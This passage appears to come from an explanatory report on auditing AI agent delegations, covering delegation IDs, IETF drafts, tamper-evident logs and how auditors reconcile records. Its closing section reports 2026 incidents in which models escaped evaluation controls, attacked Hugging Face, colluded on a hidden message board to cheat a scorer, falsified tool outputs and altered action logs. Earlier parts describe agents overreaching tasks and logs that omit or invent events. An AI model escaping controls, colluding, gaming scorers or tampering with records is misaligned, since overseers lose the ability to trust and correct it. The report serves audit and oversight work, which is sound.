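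Recall alone does not show that the hybrid method is accurate, because recall ignores events that a method wrongly includes. A method that put the 26 sales-summary calls and the 31 commission-check calls into one group would have perfect recall for both delegations. But its precision, the share of a group's events that belong to the delegation, would be only 46 per cent for the sales summary. Mishra and Sharad say that the baselines group too many events together when delegations overlap, but they report no precision figures.

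The ambiguity figures are harder to interpret. The number of groupings that fit a log is a property of the log, so it should not change with the method. It should also exceed 1 wherever the proposition applies, yet its median under the trace-only method is 1 in every workflow. The figures must measure something other than the quantity defined, and the paper does not explain what.

Mishra and Sharad's own method scores perfectly on events that passed through the gateway, with a recall of 1 and an ambiguity of 1. They acknowledge that this is true by construction, because the gateway records each event's delegation and also supplied the correct answers for the test. The gateway handled about 80 per cent of calls in the simulation, and the score excludes the rest.

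The trace-only method's low recall is the most informative result. The median delegation was split into 35 causally unconnected pieces in the parallel-reads workflow and 55 in the retries workflow, so a single trace held only a small part of the work. This supports the argument against treating each trace as a delegation, but the simulation's settings were meant to cause fragmentation, so the result does not show how common fragmentation is in real systems.

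The sub-agent workflow was supposed to test delegations that spread across separate environments, but each delegation produced one connected trace, so it is a weaker test than its name suggests. Mishra and Sharad themselves call this match between traces and delegations a coincidence of the setup. A better test would split the sub-agents' traces, measure precision as well as recall, and add a plain delegation label as a fourth baseline. In a simulation with honest agents and no lost labels, that label might identify single delegations as well as the full method does. The comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from the ID and how much from the rules around it.

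### When a delegation crosses organisations

A gateway can issue IDs and record the lineage for one organisation's agents and tools. Suppose the sales agent delegates work to a charting agent from an outside company, which passes some of it to a third company. Even if each company kept perfect records under its own IDs, the sales manager still could not connect them.

Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, points out that no single organisation sees the whole chain in such a case. Reece argues that each participant should keep records that others can combine into one account and nobody can alter without detection. Intermediate agents should also be unable to change the identity of the person they act for. Otherwise the charting company's records might name the sales agent as the customer, when the auditor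 needs to know which employee's authority the agent was using.

In May 2026, a group of IETF participants proposed a working group on this problem. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is the request for a session to discuss forming it. According to the request, system logs, traces and authorisation frameworks each capture part of what happens, but no common method connects a user's intent, the chain of delegations, the state of the permissions and the resulting actions across organisations. This makes it hard to establish who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way.

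In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Birkholz (2026) circulated a draft charter to another IETF group. The charter lists four planned results: an architecture, a data model for audit records, extensions to existing protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. The proposed group would have left audit policies and compliance rules to others.

The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), the public history of the request, gives no reason. One participant had warned in May of considerable overlap with existing groups on OAuth, workload identity, attestation and transparency logs, but it is unclear whether this influenced the decision. The IETF was willing to discuss agents in general, and IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) shows that on 11 June it approved a session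 on how agents communicate, which took place in Vienna on 23 July.

Work on auditing has continued without a working group. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) published a revised draft of *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* on 7 September. It is an individual draft, so it has no formal standing as a standard. In their design, users, agents and services each record their own part of an interaction and pass along shared identifiers that connect the records.

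The draft defines four types of record. Interaction records cover prompts, replies and approvals, while action records cover tool and service calls. Delegation records describe who gave what authority to whom, and authorisation transition records describe changes in permissions, such as a new approval or an expiry.

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. An auditor with delegation records from each step could compare the instructions. If the user's agent had passed on a price limit and the agency's agent had left it out, the user would know to ask the agency for a refund.

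The draft's sample action record has a trace ID, a reference to the prompt that led to the action, and a list of the actors in the chain, but no delegation ID. If one prompt led a user's agent to delegate two jobs to the same sub-agent, the records from both jobs could have the same trace ID and actors. This is the ambiguity in Mishra and Sharad's proposition, although different scopes or expiry times would sometimes resolve it.

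The other samples show how this could mislead an auditor. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 with permission to write to the calendar. In another, from the same trace, the user's approval at 10:02 changes a permission from reading the calendar to reading and writing. An auditor might conclude that the agent acted two minutes before it was allowed to, but the approval could equally concern a different grant, because the record does not identify which grant was changed. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders. The fix would be small, because their sample delegation record already has an ID that later records could include.

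Shared identifiers also reveal information to other companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the context passed with a request can expose the rough size and structure of a workflow and the identity or pseudonym of every earlier participant. The charting company, for example, might learn which other suppliers the sales agent had used. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of actors with an opaque identifier at an organisation's boundary. The sales company could send the charting agent a random number and privately record that it stands for `sales-q4-charts`.

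This works only if the charting company copies the number into its records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened. Every step must also be able to carry the number. Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the draft charter, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. If the sales company's whole staff used one API key for the charting service, the key would identify the company behind a request but not the delegation.

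In a dispute between companies, the party that issued the delegation IDs may have an interest in the outcome. Another individual draft submitted to the IETF would have the user sign the delegation record with a private key and publish it to an append-only log before the agent starts. The company that operates the agent could then not create or change the grant on its own. The signature would establish what the user had authorised, but each later action would still need a reliable reference to that grant.

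## Protecting the records and finding what is missing

A delegation ID connects a call to a grant only if the record containing it is accurate. Someone may have edited the record, or the logging software may have left the call out. How much an auditor can rely on a log depends first on who wrote it.

### Who writes the record

| Writer | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
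|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent and its harness | The model's requests, the results and the text in between | Effects that the tool did not report back | Whoever controls the harness, or the sub-agent if it can edit the file |
| Parent | The task it assigned and the summary it received | The individual calls | Whoever controls the parent; a false summary from the sub-agent would also mislead it |
| Gateway | Each call that passes through it, and its own decision | Calls that take another route, and what the tool did afterwards | The organisation that runs the gateway |
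| Tool | Each call that arrives, and its effect | Calls that the gateway refused, and the delegation unless the call carries its ID | The organisation that runs the tool |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and hosts contacted | The purpose of these actions, and events on other machines | Anyone with administrator access to the machine |

Most records of what agents do come from the harness, the software that runs them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The model found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. No person rechecked the verdicts on this question.

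A harness can unintentionally leave calls out of its records. SWE-agent, a widely used program for fixing software, accepts one tool call per turn. In one run, the model sent three calls in a single reply. The harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model, and they noticed only because they had kept a second log outside the harness.

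An agent's own description of its work is even weaker evidence. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. Parent agents have even less information about individual calls. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the call that starts a sub-agent in OpenClaw, an AI agent program, can show the sub-agent's task, session ID, token use and a summary of its result. An investigator could use this to work out which agent delegated to which, but would have to look elsewhere for the 26 calls in the sales run.

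The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording code built into the agent's software from interception at the boundary with other systems. A gateway uses interception, so a confused sub-agent cannot change the gateway's log unless it can reach the gateway's files. But the gateway usually belongs to the organisation that runs the agent. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that AGA's signing component does too. Such a log can protect a company from its agents, but it offers less protection to a customer in dispute with the company.

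Recording at the operating-system level captures actions that a gateway cannot. *AgentSpy* (2026) logs the system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) made by an agent and every process it starts. If the agent ran a script that opened 200 files, this log could name all 200. The log leaves out frequent system calls that do not name a file, a host or a program. It would show a connection to the chat service but probably not the message, which most programs encrypt before sending.

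Figuera proposes a protocol, Sello, in which the service that receives a call writes the record. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public key. The service carries out or refuses the call and writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. Each receipt includes a hash of the access token, which would tie the receipt to a delegation if every delegation had its own token. A dishonest service could still sign false receipts. No service had adopted Sello when Figuera described it in May 2026.

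### Detecting changes to a record

Suppose a gateway's log contains only these three records. The hashes are fictitious and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `q4-east.xlsx` | `0000` | `4b1e` |
| 2 | Read `staff-pay.xlsx` | `4b1e` | `c97a` |
| 3 | Post to the company-wide channel | `c97a` | `20d5` |

Each record's own hash covers both its content and the hash before it. If r is a record's content, H is the hash function and ∥ joins two values together, then:

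- h₁ = H(r₁ ∥ 0)
- h₂ = H(r₂ ∥ h₁)
- h₃ = H(r₃ ∥ h₂)

Suppose someone changes `staff-pay.xlsx` in record 2 to `q4-west.xlsx`. The hash of record 2 changes, perhaps to `81f3`, and no longer matches the `c97a` stored in record 3. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with another record also causes a mismatch.

Someone who edits the log could repair the chain by recalculating every hash after the edit. If the gateway signs each record with a private key, an intruder who can edit the log file but lacks the key cannot produce valid replacements. The gateway's operator has the key, so signatures do not prevent the operator from rewriting the log.

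A valid signature also shows only which key signed the record, so the auditor has to learn from another source whose key it is. By default, AGA's gateway creates a new key at each restart. The documentation that Glama reproduces warns that an auditor then cannot check evidence from before and after a restart against one expected key. Nian and colleagues rank log integrity on four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Signing protects a log less than its top rank suggests if the party under investigation holds the key.

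To check one record against a chain, an auditor needs the hashes of all the records after it. A Merkle tree allows a shorter proof by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Three records do not divide evenly into pairs, so the Flight Recorder uses the last one twice:

M = H( H(L₁ ∥ L₂) ∥ H(L₃ ∥ L₃) )

Here L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the hashes of the three complete records, and M is the root. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the operator supplies the record, L₁ and H(L₃ ∥ L₃). The auditor hashes record 2 to get L₂, combines it with L₁, combines that result with H(L₃ ∥ L₃), and checks that the final hash equals M. The operator does not have to reveal records 1 or 3. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million records needs a proof of 20 hashes.

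Because the tree uses L₃ twice, a log that really contained record 3 twice would have the same root. AGA signs the number of receipts together with the root, which would rule out this ambiguity. Anyone checking the log can also use the signed number to detect whether someone without the key has cut receipts off the end.

An operator could still discard the whole log and sign a new one. To detect this, someone outside the operator's control needs a copy of the root. If an auditor received M at 10:15 and the operator later produced a log without the pay table, the new log's root would not match M.

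The Flight Recorder computes a root Mₜ for each batch of 100 events and combines it with the value from the previous batch: Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁). It publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain. Since each value depends on all the earlier ones, nobody can remove a whole batch without breaking the sequence. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is justified when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party. For internal audits, they think a hash chain is enough if it is kept on storage that does not allow overwriting. Companies that have agreed on an auditor may find a timestamping service or a transparency log (a public append-only list) cheaper and simpler.

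### The Flight Recorder's detection tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers on a synthetic log of 10,000 events from eight kinds of tool. They edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. They also tested forks, in which a separate recorder wrote an alternative history from some position on, so that each version was consistent on its own. The table shows how many of the ten attacks of each kind the verifier detected.

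| Attack | No chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The hash chain did not detect changes to the final event because no later record contained that event's hash. The Merkle tree detected them because its root also covered the final event. Only the outside copy revealed the forks.

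These results come from a single run and follow almost entirely from how the layers work, so they can't be used to estimate how often real tampering would go unnoticed. The chain missed one of the ten tested positions only because the final event was among them. It would have missed one in 10,000 if the test had covered every position, but an attacker who knew about the weakness would target the final event.

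The edits in the test must have left the later hashes unchanged, since recalculating them would have made the chain consistent again. A fork is a better model of an attacker who controls the recorder, and neither the chain nor the tree detected one. The test also slightly favored the tree, because 10,000 is a multiple of 100 and the log therefore ended with a full batch. A live log usually ends partway through a batch, and until that batch is full, neither layer would detect a change to the newest event.

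If an attacker takes full control of the machine, the Flight Recorder protects only the history before that point. The attacker can then write false events and may also be able to rewrite events that the recorder has not yet published. Publishing more often shortens the time that events are exposed, but an operator with something to hide could delay publication, so someone has to watch for roots that are published late.

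A record can also be false when it is first written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding assistant, and then made aider write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

### Why a verified log can be incomplete

Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal because the Flight Recorder protects only the events that reach it. AGA's documentation likewise states that a verified bundle does not prove that the log includes every action. For example, the log omits the calls that AGA's gateway refused without a receipt.

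Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no check can close this gap if the party under audit wrote all the records. The argument is easy to apply to the sales run. Suppose the company claims that the sub-agent posted only once, and consider two possible histories:

- The sub-agent made 26 calls, including one post, and the company recorded all of them.
- The sub-agent made the same 26 calls and then a second post, which the company did not record.

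The log, its hashes, its signatures and any outside copy of its root are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Because the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Aider's added sentences show that software can also invent things, which would only make the auditor's job harder. One reliable independent record of a second post is enough to disprove the company's claim that there was only one, but confirming the claim requires independent evidence that would have revealed any second post.

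Reading the log more carefully does little to reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people to identify the altered records. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the originals. By majority vote, groups of three people flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals. The changes were deliberately subtle, so cruder tampering might be easier to notice.

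### What each remedy assumes

Operators can require all calls to go through the gateway. Surapani and colleagues connect this to complete mediation, a long-standing security principle that software should check every access at the point of use. Only the gateway would hold the passwords for the tools, and the network would block every other connection. This assumes the operator has found every other route to the tools, including scripts and personal accounts.

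It also assumes that the gateway is recording. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can supply signed evidence of the code it is running. An auditor could then check that the gateway matched a published version, instead of trusting the operator to have left the recorder on. The gateway would still have no record of a connection that avoided it.

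Sequence numbers can reveal lost or removed records. If a log goes from 17 to 19, record 18 is missing. This works only if the software assigns the number before the record can get lost, and if whoever removes a record cannot renumber the rest. Records missing from the end leave no gap, so detecting them also requires a reliable copy of the last number assigned.

Restarts create a similar problem. AGA's gateway keeps its receipts in memory, so stopping it destroys any unexported receipts, and the next chain has no link to the old one. An auditor could successfully verify two bundles and still have no evidence of what happened between them.

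Explicit "unknown" entries help when software detects its own failures. Mishra and Sharad's gateway already uses them for calls whose delegation it cannot identify. A recorder could do the same for gaps by writing "no records between 10:07 and 10:09" after a restart, so that readers don't mistake the gap for inactivity. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, such as an approval, because readers of the log otherwise cannot tell whether a missing phase never happened or was not recorded. An attacker who suppresses records is unlikely to leave such entries.

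A log can be checked against a second writer's record without relying on the first writer's honesty. In tests by Dai and colleagues, a program outside the harness logged the processes that ran and the messages between the harness and the model. The team compared this log with the harness's record, looking for events that appeared in only one. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. The model provider's own copies of the calls matched the outside log exactly. According to Zhao, an outside log also exposed all 28 of aider's false records.

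A smaller test in *DFAH-Bench* (2026) shows why the second record matters. The researchers deleted every tool call from the records of 48 runs on synthetic arithmetic problems from finance. Comparing these with a second record, made as each tool finished, flagged all 48 runs. A simpler check for the tools that each problem required flagged only 24, because the other 24 runs had contained only optional calls. However, both records came from the same process, so one fault could have damaged both.

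OpenClaw has a similar limitation. It keeps a transcript of each session and separate log files, with matching call IDs. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* notes that a call in the log files but not in the transcript can suggest tampering. But if OpenClaw recorded a call in neither, the two would still match. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* more clearly separates the software that writes the logs from the agent. Its interceptors log every tool request and shell command in a folder that the agent can read but not change. After the session, a script compares these logs with the agent's own account and scores their agreement from 0 to 1.

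Receipts from the tools would make a good second record, but an auditor would need all of them. Figuera warns that a public log could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass verification. To address this, the log's operator could sign a statement that the response is complete, the agent's owner could download and search the whole log, or services could publish each receipt in several independent logs.

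### Reconciling 26 calls with 27

Suppose the gateway's log for the sales summary shows the usual 26 calls, but the tools' own logs show 27. The auditor first matches the entries by call ID.

| Kind of call | Gateway's log | Tools' logs | Matched by ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Customer searches | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Chat posts | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 27 | 25 |

The totals differ by one, but three entries have no match: a search in the gateway's log, a search in the database's log and a post in the chat service's log. If G is the set of calls in the gateway's log and T is the set in the tools' logs, then:

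|T| − |G| = |T \ G| − |G \ T| = 2 − 1 = 1

The set T \ G contains the calls that only the tools recorded, and G \ T contains those that only the gateway recorded. The two logs can have equal totals and still contain different calls, because calls missing from one can offset calls missing from the other.

The two searches are almost certainly the same search, recorded by both the gateway and the database. The database's entry has no call ID, but it has the same customer name as the gateway's entry and a time within a second of it. The auditor should still mark the match as inferred, because a sub-agent could search for the same customer twice.

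That leaves one post that the gateway did not record. Several explanations are possible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The chat tool sent the message again after a slow reply | The two posts have identical text and arrived seconds apart |
| The sub-agent posted from a script that bypassed the gateway | The operating system's log shows a script connecting to the chat service at that time |
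| A person or another agent used the same account | The chat service recorded a different device or program |
| The gateway passed on the call but lost the record | The gateway's sequence numbers have a gap, or it restarted around that time |

Zhao works through a similar case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log shows only three. The log's signatures are valid, but a person may have used the same account. Zhao doesn't attribute the fourth email to the agent or a person until another record, such as the identity of the program that sent it, shows which of them was responsible.

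The auditor should treat the extra chat post the same way. If the chat service recorded only a shared account name and nobody kept an operating-system log, the auditor should report the post as unexplained and name the record that would have explained it. The company could then give each sub-agent its own chat account. Zhao also recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records, so that a company finds such gaps before an incident.

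Even if all the logs had matched at 26 calls, a script could have sent the summary to an outside website, and neither the gateway nor the three tools would have recorded it. The auditor would need a log from the network or the operating system to find that connection.

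## How an auditor uses the measurements

Matching the logs establishes what the sub-agent did, but someone still has to decide whether it should have done it.

Nian and colleagues divide an audit into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They define policy as rules that a program can check. The sales run breaks no such rule, because nobody wrote one about pay data or company-wide channels. An auditor also has to ask about purpose and amount, which are harder to reduce to rules.

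### Five questions about a delegation

| Question | Measurements needed | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the delegation permit each action? | Event records with the delegation ID, resource and decision; the permissions in force at the time | A program |
| Did the action serve the delegated purpose? | The wording of the task, the files read beforehand, copies of messages | A person who knows the task |
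| Was the amount proportionate? | Calls per permission, records returned, number of recipients, totals from similar runs | A program can find unusual values; a person judges them |
| Did authority widen down the chain? | The permissions, limits, expiry time and parent of each delegation | A program, if the lineage is complete |
| Is evidence missing? | A second writer's log, sequence numbers, "unknown" entries, state measurements | A program can find gaps; a person explains them |

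To check permission, the auditor needs the rules as they stood during the run. If an administrator had removed the pay table from the grant at 10:05, the read at 10:07 would have been a violation, even if someone restored access that afternoon. The auditor also has to check that the authorisation belongs to the call. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes a deployment that signed the authorisation and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to valid permissions, and the developers fixed this by using one signature to cover both.

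An auditor can test whether an action served a purpose by asking what the result would have lacked without it. The summary depended on the 18 sales files, but the user would still have had it without the company-wide post. An auditor can also check when an action happened. Bucci and colleagues use "ghost execution" for actions that valid credentials still authorise after their purpose has ended. The sales sub-agent finishes at about 10:11, but its grant lasts until 10:30, so a file read at 10:20 would be within the grant and serve no purpose.

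Call counts are of little use here for judging whether the sub-agent's actions were proportionate. The number of people whose pay the sub-agent read and the number who could read its message are more informative. Permission utilisation can suggest that a grant was too broad, but not that a particular action was excessive.

A program compares each delegation with its parent to find out whether authority widened. The sales agent passed on all three of its permissions unchanged, so authority neither widened nor narrowed. This comparison can miss two problems that Bucci and colleagues describe. An agent may bring in a helper without creating a delegation, so that only the authorised agent appears in the log. An agent with several delegations may also combine them to do something that none of them was meant to allow. The auditor should therefore list every grant the sub-agent held that morning,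 including the one for the commission check.

Reconciliation helps show whether evidence is missing, and gaps limit how well an auditor can answer all the other questions. The auditor can recover some evidence from an agent's output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that embeds statistical signals in text as agents write it, so an auditor with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote each part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. In a harsher test with all agent names removed, agent-level attribution was only 22 to 24 per cent. Even a perfect version would not show which agent opened the pay table, because the method only identifies who wrote a text, such as the sales summary.

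### Findings on the two calls

Suppose the auditor has established these facts:

- The gateway's and tools' logs match at 26 calls, and there are no gaps in the sequence numbers.
- Both questionable calls carry the ID `sales-q4-summary`.
- The eastern region's sales file, which the sub-agent read first, contains the note "commission rates are in staff-pay.xlsx".
- The posted message gives sales by region and adds, "Commissions for the 14-person sales team came to £84,000."
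- The company-wide channel has 900 members.
- The user asked for a summary of sales and expected to receive it privately.

The findings might then be:

| Question | Pay-table read | Company-wide post |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Served the purpose? | Doubtful: a sales file mentioned the table, but the user had not asked about commissions | No: the user did not need anyone else to receive the summary |
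| Proportionate? | Unknown: the record does not show how much of the file the sub-agent received | No: 900 people could read it |
| Authority widened? | No | No |
| Evidence missing? | The content returned by the read | The reason for choosing that channel |

The auditor should record the innocent explanation for the pay-table read as plausible, not proven. The fault lies mainly in the grant, which covered a folder containing both sales figures and salaries. Moving the pay table out of that folder would prevent a repeat. If that is impractical, future delegations could require a record of which columns and how many rows are returned from any file with pay data.

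The post is more serious because it disclosed information from the pay table. The auditor can confirm this by adding up the commission column, provided nobody has changed the table since. A total for 14 people reveals less than each person's figure would, but it still lets 900 people work out the team's average commission, £6,000.

The auditor should report that the post complied with the delegation but did not serve the delegation's purpose. The company can delete the message, tell the head of finance and limit the chat permission to the sales team's channel. Before blaming the sub-agent, the auditor should read the instructions it received. If the sales agent told it to "share the results with everyone", the mistake began with that instruction.

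### Checking for drift

A person could not repeat this audit for thousands of runs a day. Mishra and Sharad propose an automatic test that needs only metadata to pick out runs in which an agent started doing new kinds of things.

They define a delegation's envelope as the set of combinations of tool class, action, resource class and sensitivity that appear in its events and those of its descendants:

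Env(d) = { (tool class, action, resource class, sensitivity) of e : e happened under d or a descendant of d }

In the sales run, the envelope might grow like this:

| New combination | First seen at call |
|---|---|
| (files, read, document, internal) | 1 |
| (database, read, customer record, confidential) | 4 |
| (files, read, document, restricted) | 17 |
| (chat, share, message, internal) | 26 |

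The test takes a baseline, Env₀, from the early part of the run, then checks for high-impact combinations in Env(d) \ Env₀, the part of the envelope outside the baseline. It flags the delegation if it finds one and the lineage contains no matching approval of wider authority. With the first ten calls as the baseline, the pay-table read and the post are both outside it.

Whether the test flags these actions depends on what counts as high-impact. Mishra and Sharad's examples are sharing outside the organisation and writing to a sensitive resource, and the sub-agent did neither. An operator would have to add reading restricted files and posting messages to the list of high-impact actions. The envelope also needs a fifth field to identify external sharing, because its current four do not distinguish it from internal sharing.

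Their sketch also has a problem with the timing of approvals. It checks for an approval after the envelope has changed, so read literally, it would clear a run that somebody approved afterward and flag one that was approved beforehand. A better rule would require an approval from before the change that covers the new combination.

The harmless version of the sales run, in which the sub-agent posts to the sales team's own channel, would cause a false alarm because that post adds the same combination as the company-wide one. Many tasks end with delivering a result, so a baseline taken from early calls makes an ordinary final step look new. Using previous quarters' runs as the baseline would help, as would recording each post's audience.

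The test would miss the pay-table read if it were the third call instead of the 17th, because the read would then be part of the baseline. It would also miss the read if finance had labelled the pay table "internal", like the sales files. The test doesn't account for amounts either, so after one approved read of a restricted document, 200 more would add nothing to the envelope.

A subtler failure involves both of the sub-agent's delegations. Suppose the sub-agent reads the pay table for the commission check, as expected, and then includes the commission total in its sales summary. If it always posts the summary when finished, neither delegation's envelope contains anything unusual. To catch this, the auditor would have to examine everything the sub-agent did that morning under both delegations.

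Mishra and Sharad's experiments do not measure how often the test's flags are right.

### How much work a search takes

After a run is flagged, the auditor has to find the relevant records. Mishra and Sharad counted the operations needed to answer four kinds of question. These operations included joining logs from two tools, grouping events by time and translating each tool's names for its actions.

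| Question | Ordinary logs | Their format |
|---|---|---|
| What happened under this delegation across different tools? | 6–9 | 1–2 |
| How did authority pass between agents? | 5–8 | 1–2 |
| Did the envelope expand? | 7–11 | 2 |
| Did an agent gather data and then send it out? | 8–14 | 2–3 |

For example, finding everything the sales summary shared would take one filter in their format. With ordinary logs, the auditor would search each tool separately and then work out which posts belonged to the summary.

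The comparison counts steps, not the time people needed or the mistakes they made. In a small test deployment, the searches themselves ran at about the same speed either way. Some of the work also now comes earlier, because someone must first write the rules that translate each tool's actions into common verbs. Writing them is worthwhile for an organisation that investigates runs often, but perhaps not for one that does so twice a year.

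When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for the policy check on their planted attack, precision (the share of results that were correct) was 0.013 when they searched plain text and 1.0 when they searched separate fields. They then searched for whether another agent had delegated the harmful action. The plain-text search returned all 13 events that mentioned delegation, but only one was relevant, so its precision was 0.077. The search of separate fields followed the link to the parent event, and its precision was again 1.0.

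In both cases the text search found the right event, so its low precision would have slowed an investigator but not prevented them from finding the answer. It failed completely when the task was to reconstruct the whole chain of events behind the attack. The gap was smaller in another synthetic scenario, in which an agent changed the wrong environment. There, the text search returned two events, one of them correct. Each result comes from a single run.

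### How well reviewers find misuse

There is little direct evidence on how often a person or model reading an agent's log will notice misuse. Most available experiments test a related skill. In the tampering test by Dai and colleagues, for example, reviewers had to spot false entries, not accurate entries that described misuse.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied decisions made before an agent acts. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent that sometimes went beyond their requests. One group wrote rules in advance that told the system to allow an action, ask about it or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that the agent carried out.

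These figures show that an auditor should not treat an approval as proof that an action was appropriate. A manager's approval of the company-wide post would show that it was permitted, but the auditor would still have to check its purpose. The figures do not give a miss rate, because they leave out the actions that participants refused.

Automatic checks can cover every call. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that examines tool calls before they run, blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. An agent makes many calls, so false alarms add up. If they were independent, a harmless run of 26 calls would have a 27 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.988²⁶ ≈ 0.27), and an organisation with 1,000 such runs a day would have about 270 to review. Aegis looks for signs of risk in a call's arguments, and an ordinary request to open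 `staff-pay.xlsx` might not contain any.

An auditor can also use models' written reasoning. The *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes using simple monitoring of reasoning to detect and catalogue cheating by models in METR's own evaluations. Such a catalogue shows that the method finds some cases, but not how many it misses.

An organisation can estimate how much misuse its checks miss by auditing a random sample of the runs they didn't flag. If 3 per cent of those runs contained misuse, a sample of 100 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them, so finding no misuse in 100 runs is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 3 per cent. This assumes that the auditor recognises misuse when they see it, an ability nobody has measured well. Planting a few known cases in the sample would help test that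 ability.

### What practitioners want from a log

The people who use agents want better records but don't always read the ones they have. In an October 2026 study, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions:

- 57.9 per cent wanted persistent information or audit logs.
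- 56.1 per cent wanted finer control over permissions or resources.
- 45.8 per cent wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed.
- 42.1 per cent said they sometimes skipped or reduced their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

One interviewee imagined a map of the file system that showed an agent's path: "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw". Another said it was not really possible to see what sub-agents were doing or what instructions they were using. A third had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Like the sales sub-agent, this agent stayed within its permissions but went beyond its task.

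Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make important actions easier to find instead of just showing more. For the sales run, a good log might open with the footprint, meaning all the resources that the sub-agent and its descendants read, changed or shared. A summary like "Read 18 sales files and staff-pay.xlsx; searched customer records; posted to the company-wide channel" takes a few seconds to read and includes both questionable calls. The full records would still be available to anyone investigating.

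The survey's respondents were volunteers from professional networks and social media who reported their own practices. They were software practitioners, not auditors, and an auditor who has to defend a finding months later may need details that a developer would skip.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

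*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators found in about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, that included the models' unedited reasoning. They established that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They could also identify the agent that started the board. The models' reasoning indicated that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

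In more than 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of the total, agents had falsified the output of a tool call. The cases that the investigators saw were easy to notice because the agents were only testing the technique. Agents also altered some action logs that they could reach, but the transcripts came from a different source, and the investigators saw no successful changes to that source. If the transcripts had been built from the logs that agents could reach, the evidence would have been much weaker.

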